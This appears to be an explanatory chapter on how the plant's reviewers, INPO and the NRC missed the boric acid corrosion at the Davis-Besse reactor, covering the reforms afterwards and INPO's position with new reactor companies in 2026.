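The cavity was five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide, with an area of 20 to 30 square inches at the surface. It went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel, leaving only the cladding, which was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick. The cladding had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor and had bulged outwards by about an eighth of an inch. The inspection team concluded that the corrosion had been under way for at least four years. A much smaller cavity had begun to form beside nozzle 2.

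### How near was an accident?

If the cladding had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water through the hole. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2008) notes that this would have triggered the plant's emergency systems. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concludes that if those systems had failed, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material. A burst would therefore not have made a meltdown inevitable, although operators can override working emergency pumps, as they did at Three Mile Island.

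FirstEnergy, the NRC and GAO judged the danger differently. In autumn 2001, before anyone knew about the cavity, the company argued that the reactor could run safely until the end of March 2002. The NRC inspection team later called the damage "an unacceptable reduction in the margin of safety", but noted that the cladding had held. The team's instructions excluded any assessment of risk, so it did not estimate how much longer the cladding would have lasted.

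GAO was the most critical. It called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island, and said the bulging cladding showed signs of cracking, which the inspection team had not mentioned. It also concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk when it let the plant run until February.

The company's investigators estimated that the cavity had grown by an average of about two inches a year. At that rate, running until the end of March, as the company had wanted, would have added about a quarter of an inch. Another two-year operating cycle would have added about four inches, leaving the cladding to hold the pressure over a much larger area. The company could easily have missed the cavity for another two years. It had already restarted the reactor in 1996, 1998 and 2000 without examining the steel at the centre of the head, and in 2002 it noticed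 the damage only when a nozzle tipped over during a repair.

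## How the plant's reviewers, INPO and the regulator missed the corrosion

Several groups besides the engineers who left acid on the reactor vessel head in April 2000 could have caught the problem. Davis-Besse had quality auditors and an in-house group of safety engineers. INPO evaluated the plant every year or two, and the NRC kept inspectors there permanently. Most of these reviewers saw some sign of the leak and several wrote it down, but nobody connected the signs until a nozzle tipped over in March 2002.

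### Reviewers inside the plant

The plant's quality assurance department audited the April 2000 outage and praised the "aggressive cleaning of boric acid accumulation" from the head, although a thick layer of acid was still there. The auditors wrote that engineers had shown "noteworthy persistence" in getting the head thoroughly clean. They later told the NRC task force that they had relied on the plant's condition report, the form on which staff describe a problem and what they did about it. They had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes.

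Many people at the plant had the same impression. The task force's working notes, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), list facts the members had gathered by August 2002, some of which they still meant to verify. According to the notes, managers knew that the cleaning was incomplete, while more junior staff thought the whole head was clean. A former vice president had watched the tape made before the cleaning but did not see the later one until autumn 2001.

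The company created the Independent Safety Engineering Group after the feedwater failure of 1985 so that engineers outside the daily work could question it, and the group should therefore have been harder to satisfy. In August 1999 it reviewed the plant's search for leaking reactor coolant. It considered the overall response appropriate but found that nobody took real responsibility for the leakage procedure. Its main concern was that staff had misclassified the leak and so taken the wrong action. These criticisms were good, but the task force could not find any improvement that came from them, and the plant's next big search for leaks, in April 2000, was less thorough than the last. The company disbanded the group that year and gave its work to the quality assurance department, which approved of that search.

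Another internal body, the Nuclear Review Board, pointed out in 2001 that an active coolant leak was fouling the containment's air coolers. Staff already knew that and needed someone to insist on finding the leak.

Employees could also take concerns to an ombudsman. In 1998 a worker who had to replace a bearing in one of the air coolers complained that he might breathe in boric acid dust because he had no respirator. Investigators confirmed there was acid on the cooler but did not identify its source. In 2000 somebody raised a concern about how much of the head the crew had cleaned. The task force thought this clearly belonged in the ombudsman's programme, but found no sign that the ombudsman had handled it formally.

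The company's own investigators found a similar pattern when they re-examined 22 condition reports. In slides presented to the NRC, they said engineers and control room staff had underestimated the effect on the plant and given the reports a low priority. The plant also had a process for analysing hazards in detail, but it had become optional over the years, and staff did not use it for the air coolers, the clogged filters or the acid on the head.

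In 1995 EPRI published a guidebook on boric acid corrosion that described how to detect leaks too small to measure directly. It recommended watching for air coolers losing performance and for high levels of particles in the containment's air. Davis-Besse had both symptoms for years but had not put the guidance into its corrosion programme.

The companies with Babcock & Wilcox reactors also had an owners' group, which studied common technical problems and sent its members reports but never checked whether members acted on them. Its former chairman told the task force that each company's representative on the group's committees was expected to make sure the company did. Davis-Besse's representative said that the reports were sent for information and that nothing ensured a plant carried out the actions in them.

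### What INPO saw

INPO has not published its evaluations of Davis-Besse. The clearest public evidence of their contents is three short entries in the NRC task force's notes. INPO's rating of the plant had fallen from 1 to 2 "within the last few years". INPO had noted chronic leaks of reactor coolant, but not the boric acid on the head. It had also given the plant credit for cleaning its air coolers with a power washer, because this reduced workers' radiation dose.

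The task force's published report does not mention these entries. It says only that some "third-party reviews" noted the long history of leaks and the corroded spray valve but did not connect the available symptoms. This is close enough to the notes that INPO was probably one of the third parties. However, the task force was investigating the NRC, and its description of its methods mentions interviews with the owners' group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, EPRI, the company that repaired the nozzles and the French regulator, but not INPO. GAO also limited its later inquiry to the NRC, so neither investigation set out to explain what INPO had missed or why.

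At its usual interval of 17 months to two years, INPO would have evaluated Davis-Besse three or four times between 1996 and 2001. The dates, reports and ratings from individual visits remain confidential, as does what the teams told the company's chief executive at the exit meetings. INPO may have warned him that managers were putting production first, as it warned James Everett about weak supervision at Peach Bottom, or it may have told him that he had one of the best plants in the country. It isn't clear whether the rating fell before the cavity was discovered. INPO also wrote an analysis of the event, which it circulated to operators in confidence. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported in December that the analysis had leaked two weeks earlier.

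If the rating did fall before 2002, INPO had noticed a decline that the NRC's indicators did not show. But a 2 is still a good mark on a scale of 5. It would not have embarrassed anyone at the chief executives' annual meeting or worried the insurer, so none of the pressures that make INPO's findings effective would have applied.

The praise for the power washer is more troubling. The plant needed an efficient way to wash acid off its coolers only because it was washing them so often, and the acid came from a leak that nobody had found. A radiation specialist on an INPO team was right to approve of a method that exposed workers to less radiation. But INPO's teams also examine equipment reliability, the use of operating experience and how managers correct problems, all of which were failing at Davis-Besse.

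An INPO team that came while the plant was running could not have looked at the reactor head. But the records of the filter changes and cooler cleanings were available all year. INPO was also well placed to recognise how unusual the frequency of this work was, since its staff visited every plant in the country and could have asked how many others were changing filters every day or two that were normally changed monthly.

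### What the NRC's inspectors knew

The NRC had even more of the evidence. The regional branch chief who supervised Davis-Besse's inspectors kept a daily logbook, and between December 1998 and February 2002 he often noted the cooler cleanings and clogged filters. He told the NRC task force that he normally raised such matters at the region's morning meeting, which senior managers attended. One of those managers later remembered the filters, another remembered a briefing about the coolers, and the others remembered neither.

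When the branch chief asked the company about the leakage, he got plausible answers, usually that flanges or relief valves were leaking. A sceptical engineer could have found weaknesses in both explanations. The company had checked the flanges during a short outage in spring 1999 and found no leaks, yet staff kept blaming them. The relief valves release steam from the top of the pressuriser, and steam carries much less boric acid than the water in the rest of the system. The task force found no evidence that anyone at the plant or the NRC had asked whether the valves could account for so much acid.

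The resident inspectors discussed the leakage in five consecutive reports between February and September 1999. In the last one they noted that the source of the rust in the filters was still unknown and that the company planned a thorough search during the next outage. No inspector checked whether the search took place. When the NRC summarised the year's inspections to assess the plant, it included two entries from these reports, both complimentary, and did not mention the rust.

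Other inspectors came close to the head without recognising the problem. During the 1998 outage, one watched tests on parts of the head at about the time staff were cleaning it. In April 2000, another observed tests on the weld between the head and its flange in the same week staff were filming the piles of acid. He also reviewed a condition report about acid that had prevented an inspection of the head's bolts, and he judged the company's response appropriate. Radiation specialists twice examined the precautions for cleaning the air coolers, and one was in the containment while a crew did the work. They assessed the radiation hazard but did not ask why the coolers needed cleaning.

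The best opportunity came at the start of that outage, when the senior resident inspector learned of boric acid on the head. The condition report, which included photographs, described red-brown deposits up to an inch and a half thick and estimated that 15 gallons had come out through the weep holes. The inspector remembered white crystals in an amount that did not alarm him, and he was not sure which report he had read. He neither followed it up nor told his supervisor. He had inspected the corroded spray valve the year before, had formed a good opinion of the plant's new corrosion programme, and trusted it to deal with the head.

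His supervisors got another chance in early 2001. From 26 February to 9 March, according to the NRC inspection report, three inspectors examined how well the plant found and corrected its own problems. Plants write thousands of condition reports a year, so the team chose which ones to read from a list of one-line summaries. The entry for the 15 gallons of red-brown acid was "Inspection of the reactor flange indicated boric acid leakage from the weep holes." The team did not select it, and nobody in the regional office had suggested looking into leakage.

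The NRC had a 1991 procedure for inspecting boric acid corrosion programmes, but regional offices could choose whether to use it. They used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and never at Davis-Besse, even after the spray valve corroded. In September 2001, less than six months before the company found the cavity, the agency cancelled the procedure because inspectors hardly ever used it.

### A good performer

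Under the oversight system the NRC introduced in April 2000, a plant received extra inspections only if an inspector made a significant finding or one of its performance indicators crossed a threshold. Davis-Besse's indicators were all green, the best category. The coolant leakage indicator turned from green to white at half the permitted rate, which was half a gallon a minute for leaks from unidentified sources, and the plant stayed below that. Its leakage had reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, which would have led to an extra inspection if the indicator had existed then.

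In a letter dated 1 May 2000, sent with its *Davis-Besse Inspection Report 50-346/2000001(DRP)* (2000), the NRC told the company that the plant had operated "safely and in a conservative manner" during the period up to 1 April. Plant staff found the acid on the reactor head within days of that date.

GAO found that the NRC carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant's owner a good performer. This finding is central to GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), which also called the damage the most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. A good record reduced scrutiny, which made the record more likely to stay good. Because the NRC has limited staff, giving good performers less attention is reasonable as long as their records are accurate. INPO has since adopted a version of this policy by sending smaller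 teams to its better plants.

The regional office was also short of staff. According to the NRC task force's notes, Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector for about a year around 1999. The regional project engineer's post, which supported the residents, was vacant for eight months, filled for three, and vacant for another eight. The plant had nine project managers at headquarters in ten years. The branch chief was also responsible for Clinton, an Illinois plant with serious performance problems. Neither resident inspector had training on boric acid.

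The NRC's capacity to learn from events elsewhere had shrunk even more. According to the notes, its office for analysing operating experience had once employed more than 80 people, but the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff now did this work. Many NRC staff, like those at Davis-Besse, did not know about the corroded heads at Turkey Point and Salem.

More staff would have helped, but a shortage seems unlikely to explain everything, because the branch chief, the resident inspectors and several visiting inspectors saw the symptoms. The task force concluded that the residents had most, if not all, of the information needed to determine that a nozzle was leaking. They did not treat it as urgent because the total leakage was within the legal limit and the company always had an explanation.

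### The shutdown decision of 2001

The NRC became much more concerned about nozzles after inspectors at Oconee found cracks running around them in early 2001. In August it issued Bulletin 2001-01, which asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. All the Babcock & Wilcox reactors were in this group. By the end of November inspectors had found cracked nozzles at every one except Davis-Besse, and at all but one of those they had found cracks running around the nozzles, the more dangerous kind.

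FirstEnergy's *Response to NRC Bulletin 2001-01 for the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* used an industry model of how time and temperature produce cracks to compare the plant with Oconee 3. The company wanted to wait until its refuelling outage at the end of March 2002. NRC staff were not convinced and drafted an order, effective immediately, that would have required the plant to shut down by 31 December 2001.

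The NRC never issued the shutdown order. The company sent more information and met NRC staff, and according to the NRC notes it showed them videotapes of the reactor head. The staff then voted, with three people in favour of a shutdown and between ten and thirteen in favour of letting the plant run. The NRC and the company agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February, about halfway between the dates they had wanted. In return, the company promised to take measures to reduce the risk of a nozzle breaking in the meantime and to examine the inside of every nozzle wall, which a visual inspection cannot show.

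According to the notes, the staff allowed the extra time largely because the company's description of its earlier inspections led them to believe that Davis-Besse had carried out a strong visual inspection of the head. It had not, and a reply to the bulletin contained a good deal of inaccurate information even though 12 to 16 people at the company had reviewed it. The company told the task force that the NRC had asked how anyone could have inspected a head with acid still on it, but had never pursued the question. There was also no process for verifying what an operator said when it asked to keep a reactor running.

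The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a campaign group, accused the NRC of shelving both the order and its own staff's judgement. But most of the staff who took part in the vote were willing to let the plant run. The deadline was also hard to defend. According to the task force's notes, 31 December was "an arbitrary date", so it was difficult to show that the plant would be safe on that day and unsafe six weeks later.

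The extra 47 days probably added very little to the cavity. But the NRC did not know the cavity existed, so the small amount of added corrosion is little evidence of whether it decided well.

GAO looked mainly at how the NRC decided to let the plant keep running. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff borrowed the guidance for changing a reactor's licence. They first decided that the plant failed several of the safety tests in that guidance, then let it run without recording whether or how it now passed them. The agency gave no rationale for more than a year. The NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* (2002) lists a staff evaluation of the company's response, dated 3 December 2002, nine months after the discovery of the cavity.

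The NRC staff had also estimated the risk of an accident. GAO hired three professors of nuclear engineering to check the figures, and they found substantial errors. The staff had not calculated the estimate's uncertainty, which the consultants thought was large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. Even so, the estimated risk was higher than the NRC generally accepts. GAO said the records were too poor for it to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

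In a December 2002 report, the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, made a more serious accusation. He concluded that the staff had let the plant run past the deadline largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy, and that in practice they had required proof of danger before they would order a shutdown. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected this and said his staff had based the decision on safety. The two accounts can be reconciled, because someone who honestly believes that six weeks will make little difference to safety will naturally give more weight to the cost of closing a plant in midwinter.

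The NRC also disagreed with two of GAO's five recommendations, which were to develop better ways to spot declining safety early and specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. GAO repeated both after reading the agency's objections. GAO had the stronger case on early detection, since Davis-Besse's indicators were all green when only a third of an inch of steel was preventing a major accident.

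### The premise of 1993

Plant staff, the reactor owners and the NRC all relied on the same argument for why a cracked nozzle was not urgent. After a nozzle cracked at the Bugey plant in France in 1991, the NRC asked American owners to assess the danger. It accepted their answer in a safety evaluation of 19 November 1993. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Pressure Boundary Integrity Issues* gives the three parts of the argument:

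- The cracks would mostly run along the nozzle, so the nozzle would not break off.
- A cracked nozzle would leak detectably before it failed catastrophically.
- Staff would see the leak during routine visual inspections before it seriously damaged the head.

Oconee disproved the first part in 2001, and Davis-Besse disproved the third a year later. The third part was always the weakest because it depended on what staff did as well as on how the metal behaved. It was true only if staff at every plant could see the head, cleaned off old acid and recognised fresh acid, and at Davis-Besse they could see little more than half of the head.

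Nobody had made sure that plants met these conditions. The NRC task force found that the agency had accepted the owners' position without independently verifying several key assumptions, including that the plants' corrosion programmes worked. The owners' group did not check either. At Davis-Besse, engineers and managers knew little about the analysis they were relying on. One engineer had never read it, and another, who had been responsible for evaluating boric acid corrosion, did not remember that it discussed damage to the head.

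In March 1994 an engineer at the plant reported that Davis-Besse might have been wrong to close its formal commitment on nozzle cracking. The plant dismissed the report that May, arguing that its ordinary leak inspections were enough and that the NRC had only recommended more careful ones. It used the safety case to justify poor inspections, even though the safety case assumed good ones.

In 1993 NRC staff recognised that some plants might run with leaks too small for routine inspections to find, and suggested that the industry consider more sensitive leak detectors. By 2002 no American operator had installed any for this purpose. People at the NRC and in the industry came to regard boric acid on a reactor vessel head as untidy rather than dangerous, because they expected it to dry into harmless crystals. The task force's NRC notes quote an unattributed remark, "Boric acid on the head is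 good".

It seems likely that INPO shared this view, though this is not publicly known. Its reviewers came from the same plants and had read the same technical reports. If they had thought a persistent small leak might be destroying the head, they would hardly have commended the plant for how it cleaned the coolers.

### Why more reviewers did not help

People usually justify several layers of review by pointing out that one reviewer will catch what another misses. The arithmetic is impressive if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are three of them, and each misses 20 percent of serious defects. (These figures are invented.) The chance that all three miss the same defect is

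0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that all three rely on a premise that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and that when it is wrong, none of them can see the defect. In the other 90 percent of cases they work independently, as before. The chance that all three miss a defect becomes

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.107, or about 10.7 percent.

That is more than 13 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared premise. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same quality, or making each of the three twice as careful, reduces the figure only to about 10.1 percent. Halving the chance that the premise is wrong reduces it to about 5.8 percent. Once there are a few competent reviewers, having someone test their shared premise is therefore much more useful than adding another reviewer who accepts it.

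An outsider would have trouble noticing that the reviewers tend to miss the same defects. Each reviewer in the example misses 28 percent of defects, so someone who measured them separately and assumed they were independent would expect all three to miss the same defect about 2 percent of the time. The reviewers would also agree often, which would look like confirmation. In April 1994 an NRC review compared the agency's assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and concluded that they were essentially the same. The NRC took this as a good sign, though the same review found that the agency had missed one of its required readings of the INPO report.

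The example exaggerates the effect of the 1993 premise, which made the corrosion harder for reviewers to recognise but not impossible. In 1999 chemists at an outside laboratory examined dust from the filters and correctly suggested a small steam leak, without needing a theory about nozzles. But at the plant, anyone who asked about the acid could get a reassuring answer that seemed to have the approval of the industry and the regulator.

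The reviewers also all depended on information from the company. The quality auditors read the condition report, and the NRC's inspectors read a one-line summary of another report on the same acid. The headquarters staff who voted in 2001 relied on the company's account of its inspections. A mistake in the plant's description of the head could therefore mislead every later reviewer, however careful. The February 2002 inspection did not depend on anyone noticing a leak or describing it correctly, because ultrasonic tests examined the metal of every nozzle.

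French operators began replacing their reactor vessel heads after the discovery at Bugey, and operators in Sweden, Spain and Japan also replaced some of theirs. According to the NRC task force's notes, the agency thought the French were overreacting and never asked them why they were replacing the heads.

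## Changes after Davis-Besse and INPO's position in 2026

The NRC responded publicly to the Davis-Besse corrosion with a task force, a management review and a plan. INPO kept its response confidential, but one of its reports reached the newspapers before the end of 2002. In it, INPO warned that other plants might share Davis-Besse's priorities.

### INPO's confidential warning

Schaefer's December 2002 radio report, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, summarised INPO's analysis of the corrosion after someone leaked it to the New York Times. INPO told the utilities that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that this could be a broader problem in the industry.

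Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* quoted from what was probably the same document in *Secret Study Suggests Nuclear Plant Fiascoes Likely* (Koff, 2002). According to the article, INPO had found that pressure to keep a plant running was a factor in all but one of the significant reactor problems since 1993. Given the growing competition between electricity companies, INPO thought this pressure "may be a notable contributor to future significant events". It also expected more cracks and leaks like those at Davis-Besse as plants aged. In the same article, a Nuclear Energy Institute official said the public should feel good about the layers of protection built into the plants.

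INPO's figure doesn't establish that pressure to keep running makes incidents more likely, because INPO did not also look at plants that had none. Managers at every plant feel some of this pressure, so anyone who investigates an incident is likely to find it. Hausman's later finding that safety improved after utilities sold their reactors also counts against the prediction, although safety measures can miss slow damage. INPO's diagnosis does seem right for Davis-Besse. Koff put the cost of replacement power during a shutdown at hundreds of thousands of dollars a day in many cases, which gives managers a strong reason not to look for problems.

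INPO's spokesman, Terry Young, would not discuss the report. He said the industry was taking the lessons seriously and that human failings accounted for a growing share of plants' problems.

NRC officials hoped INPO might press for improvements they could not easily demand themselves. FirstEnergy was proposing to install a sensitive leak detection system at Davis-Besse, the first of its kind in the United States, though a dozen European and Canadian plants had used the technology for a decade. Schaefer reported that the company hoped the system would spare it more stringent inspections. Brian Sheron of the NRC said the agency could require such detectors if public safety demanded them, but would otherwise have to weigh the costs against the benefits. INPO does not have to do this before making a recommendation, so it could in principle act sooner.

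### The task force's 51 recommendations

The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations on 30 September 2002, and the agency's senior managers accepted 49 of them on 26 November, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The staff issued a plan for carrying them out in March 2003. The managers gave their reasons in a memorandum, *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report* (Paperiello, 2002).

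Many of the accepted recommendations addressed particular mistakes at Davis-Besse. The NRC would inspect operators' boric acid corrosion programmes, which had been optional for its regional offices. Its inspectors would periodically review the reactor head and nozzles in person, by remote camera or on videotape. An inspector who had watched the tapes of April 2000 would have seen the piles of acid. The task force also wanted the engineering code to require inspections of the bare metal under the insulation, and the agency to reconsider the models that predicted which plants would develop cracks first. FirstEnergy had relied on such a model when it asked in 2001 to keep the plant running.

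One of the two rejected recommendations was that the NRC study how operators considered cost when deciding how to inspect and repair nozzles. The managers replied that the agency's job was to set requirements, and that operators could choose how to meet them on economic or other grounds. This fairly describes the NRC's legal role. But three days later Koff published INPO's finding about production pressure, so the NRC declined to study how money influenced inspections while INPO was telling its members how important that influence was.

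The other rejected recommendation would have let NRC staff formally review industry reports that were important to safety at many plants but had not been submitted for approval. The managers answered that existing rules already made operators submit any plant change with more than a negligible effect on safety, and that staff could still read any technical literature. They had a point, since the NRC had read the owners' 1993 argument about cracked nozzles and accepted it anyway. Formal review would help only if reviewers tested the reports' assumptions. But if the NRC never formally reviews a mistaken report, every plant that uses it may repeat the mistake.

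The managers left it to the responsible offices to check whether work already under way satisfied the recommendations and to estimate what the rest would cost. GAO complained in May 2004 that the NRC had proposed nothing to help the agency monitor whether such follow-up took place. GAO added that both it and the NRC had previously identified some of the weaknesses behind the Davis-Besse incident, and that these persisted. The task force shared this concern and had asked the NRC to find out whether it had carried out the recommendations of its earlier lessons-learned reviews, which the managers agreed to do.

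The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* (December 2024) lists new requirements for what operators must look for, more training for inspectors on corrosion and leaks, and a reorganised programme for learning from operating experience. After the new inspections, many plants also installed reactor heads with more crack-resistant alloys. This is probably the most dependable improvement, because preventing cracks doesn't rely on someone noticing a leak.

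### Who judges safety culture

Better nozzle inspections would not help with the next unfamiliar problem. FENOC had blamed its own management for neglecting safety, and in June 2003 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety held a workshop on how to detect such neglect in time. The talks are in the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop* (2003).

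Thomas Murley, a safety consultant, said that nobody could really measure safety culture in numbers. Scrams, forced outages and the other usual indicators get worse only when a plant is already well into a decline, and a high capacity factor can hide problems with ageing equipment for some time. He wanted regulators to look for earlier signs, such as superficial explanations for odd equipment behaviour or a weak response to other plants' experience, both of which Davis-Besse had shown. He added that an operator may dispute that anything is wrong if the regulator intervenes early, but a late intervention may not stop the decline before it becomes dangerous.

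Charles Dugger of the Nuclear Energy Institute agreed that safety culture could not be measured objectively and concluded that the NRC should not try to regulate it. He argued that a rule could become a minimum standard and that too much regulation can undermine good management. This was close to Wilkinson's view of regulation in 1980, and the Kemeny Commission's findings support it. Dugger also argued, much less convincingly, that existing regulation already covered safety culture through routine inspections, performance indicators and the NRC's oversight process. All of these had been in place at Davis-Besse while the acid was eating through the head.

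INPO was already trying to describe a good safety culture, and George Felgate presented its list of attributes at the workshop. In 2004 it issued its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which call for leaders to put safety first in their decisions and for staff to keep a questioning attitude. The principles gave reviewers and plant managers a common vocabulary. Under an industry guideline, *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, plants should assess themselves in INPO's terms by considering condition reports, audits, NRC inspections, employees' complaints and other evidence together, which nobody had done at Davis-Besse.

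The guideline gives the main responsibility to the plant's own leaders, who can change how the plant works. At Davis-Besse, however, the leaders were also a large part of the problem, so INPO's teams judge safety culture themselves during an evaluation and discuss it with the company's chief executive at the end.

The NRC went further than Dugger wanted, though it did not write a detailed rule. Its training guide for inspectors, *Safety Culture in the ROP*, describes how the agency changed its oversight process in 2006 because of Davis-Besse. When inspectors find a violation or another failing, they also record the habit that did most to cause it, such as carrying on instead of stopping to investigate something uncertain. Several findings with the same cause in one assessment period count as a theme. If the theme appears in three consecutive assessments, it becomes a formal issue. Even then,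 the NRC does not conclude that a plant has a poor safety culture until qualified staff have assessed it separately.

In 2014 the NRC adopted a list of ten traits of a healthy safety culture that it had drawn up with the industry. Sharing a list makes it easier for managers to compare criticism from different reviewers, but it also means the industry and the NRC may overlook the same things.

The new system might not have exposed the problems at Davis-Besse, because it starts from inspectors' findings, and the inspectors there had not recognised the acid as a problem worth pursuing. They would also have had little reason to examine the bonus scheme that favoured production. Inspectors assess 12 of the guide's 35 characteristics, including whether incentives favour safety, only in the extra inspections that follow signs of trouble, and Davis-Besse's indicators showed none.

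The same difficulty affects the full assessments of safety culture. According to an NRC account, the commissioners told the staff to consider such an assessment when a plant had fallen to the third of the oversight system's five columns. A later NRC review recommended allowing independent evaluations once a plant reached the second column, but a plant with Davis-Besse's record in 2001 would have been in the first.

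### Penalties and restart

The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history and over four times the one for Peach Bottom. The company paid another $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department. Federal juries later convicted two former employees of misleading the NRC about inspections of the reactor head, though neither went to prison.

As at Peach Bottom, the shutdown almost certainly cost far more than the penalties. The reactor stayed closed for about two years. If replacement power cost $200,000 a day, near the bottom of the range in Koff's article, the total was about $146 million before any repairs. Those losses would have been a very strong argument for a manager who wanted to spend a few extra days cleaning the head in April 2000, but they were known only afterward.

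FirstEnergy had promised to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the reactor head and changed the safety culture. The replacement was easy to verify, but to check the culture the NRC carried out a special inspection of management and human performance, and issued its report on 27 February (NRC, 2004). The inspectors examined the company's own assessment of its culture, an outside assessment, and the tools the company would use to monitor itself after the restart.

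NRC inspections found that Davis-Besse still had problems. One looked at whether staff felt free to raise safety concerns, after a survey in November had suggested difficulties. Conditions had generally improved, but managers could not tell whether their messages to staff were working. They had communicated badly about two events, which made some people less willing to report their own errors. In another report, dated 31 March 2004, the NRC (2004) said managers did not always foresee how staff would react to their decisions and had not dealt effectively with complaints about working hours. Some departments still had a poor view of the plant's safety culture.

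The NRC nevertheless concluded in 2004 that the plant was ready to restart. It continued its extra inspections until 2009 and reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organisations. Attitudes may take years to change, so waiting until they had changed completely would have meant keeping the reactor shut almost indefinitely. The long period of extra checks was a sensible compromise, and it gave the NRC independent reviews that it could use, which it does not get from INPO's evaluations.

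### The cracks of 2010

Davis-Besse's nozzles cracked again six years after the restart. In June 2010 Matthew Wald reported in the New York Times that the company had assumed the problem was solved, but that the new head showed the same pattern of leakage (reprinted in part by the Society of Environmental Journalists, 2010). The replacement head had come from an unfinished plant in Michigan, and its nozzles were also made of Alloy 600, the material that had cracked in the original head.

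The inspections worked much better than the repair. The company's own staff and contractors found the cracks with ultrasonic tests during a refuelling outage, before the acid had made another large cavity. Because they were testing the metal itself, they did not have to decide whether brown powder was old or new.

The discovery of the cracks in 2010 is good evidence that the new inspection requirements worked, but weaker evidence about the plant's safety culture, because a badly managed plant would also have found them if it had carried out the same tests properly. A strange symptom that no procedure covered would be a better test of the cultural reforms, since such cracks were a familiar problem by 2010.

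### Start-ups outside INPO

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. By 2026, dozens of other companies were planning to build reactors in the United States, and most had never built one. Some meant to run the reactors themselves instead of selling them to utilities.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), published by E&E News in April, examined nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme. President Trump had set a goal for the programme's reactors to sustain a fission reaction by 4 July. Only one of the nine companies took part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is a looser tie than operator membership.

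| Company | Relationship with INPO in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | In the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme, possibly in 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Called joining possible but made no commitment |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

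Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said it was too early to commit. INPO had designed its methods for larger reactors, and Aalo first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Until then, it would follow best practices from INPO and others. Aalo was in a programme that hoped to have reactors running in less than three months, so waiting was harder to justify than it would be for a company that had only drawings. Following INPO's published practices also leaves out much of what makes INPO effective, since no team from other companies comes to check and no chief executive has to explain a poor rating to his peers.

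Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, explained more bluntly that new companies question any expense that does not contribute directly to profit. They have not seen INPO make a plant more reliable, he said, so they tend to see it as more red tape.

Jeff Place, an executive vice president of INPO, said the institute was already in contact with most of the leading companies. Eleven were in the supplier programme, seven more had signed confidentiality agreements, and INPO had begun talking to another five. It had not spoken to some of the companies in the pilot. INPO had invited newcomers to join an advisory committee, where they could influence how the institute adapted to new kinds of reactor. It had also helped bring a next-generation reactor into operation in China. Some developers also wanted INPO's help training operators, which utilities had traditionally handled.

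Place argued that high standards save money, because recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but the model had no unreviewed American plants for comparison. The savings would also be smaller for a small reactor. At the $60 per megawatt-hour used earlier for a large plant, a 10-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses $14,400 of electricity, against nearly $1.3 million for one the size of Davis-Besse. A start-up might reasonably doubt that INPO's help would pay for itself.

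INPO's better argument, which persuaded the utilities in 1979, is that an accident at any plant would cause trouble for the whole industry. Place warned that this includes an accident at a newcomer's plant. But INPO's founders all had costly plants in operation or under construction, and each could lose them because of another company's mistake. A start-up with one small test reactor has much less to lose, while an accident there could harm every established operator. The utilities therefore have more reason to want the start-ups in INPO than the start-ups have to join.

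Insurers may push reactor companies to join INPO. They use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, so a company that stays outside could find insurance expensive or hard to get. This pressure will grow as companies move from designing reactors to operating them.

On 21 July 2026, TerraPower announced that INPO had accepted it as an operating member, making it the first advanced reactor company to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC issued its construction permit in March, and the company plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, so INPO can examine its training and management well before the plant starts.

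TerraPower was easier to recruit than most companies because it was already in the supplier programme and its plant is large enough for reliability to be worth a great deal of money. It was not one of the nine pilot companies. Its membership shows that INPO can admit a company with an unconventional reactor, but the smaller start-ups may not follow.

### A smaller role for the NRC

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to reduce bureaucracy and speed up reactor deployment, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). The NRC has since been moving resources from oversight to licensing and plans to inspect power plants less often.

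Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified many of these plans by pointing to the industry's safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's examination of a utility was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and that INPO had made today's levels of safety and reliability possible. Nieh has not said that INPO's evaluations will replace the NRC's inspections, but he now openly treats the industry's good habits as a reason for the NRC to do fewer inspections.

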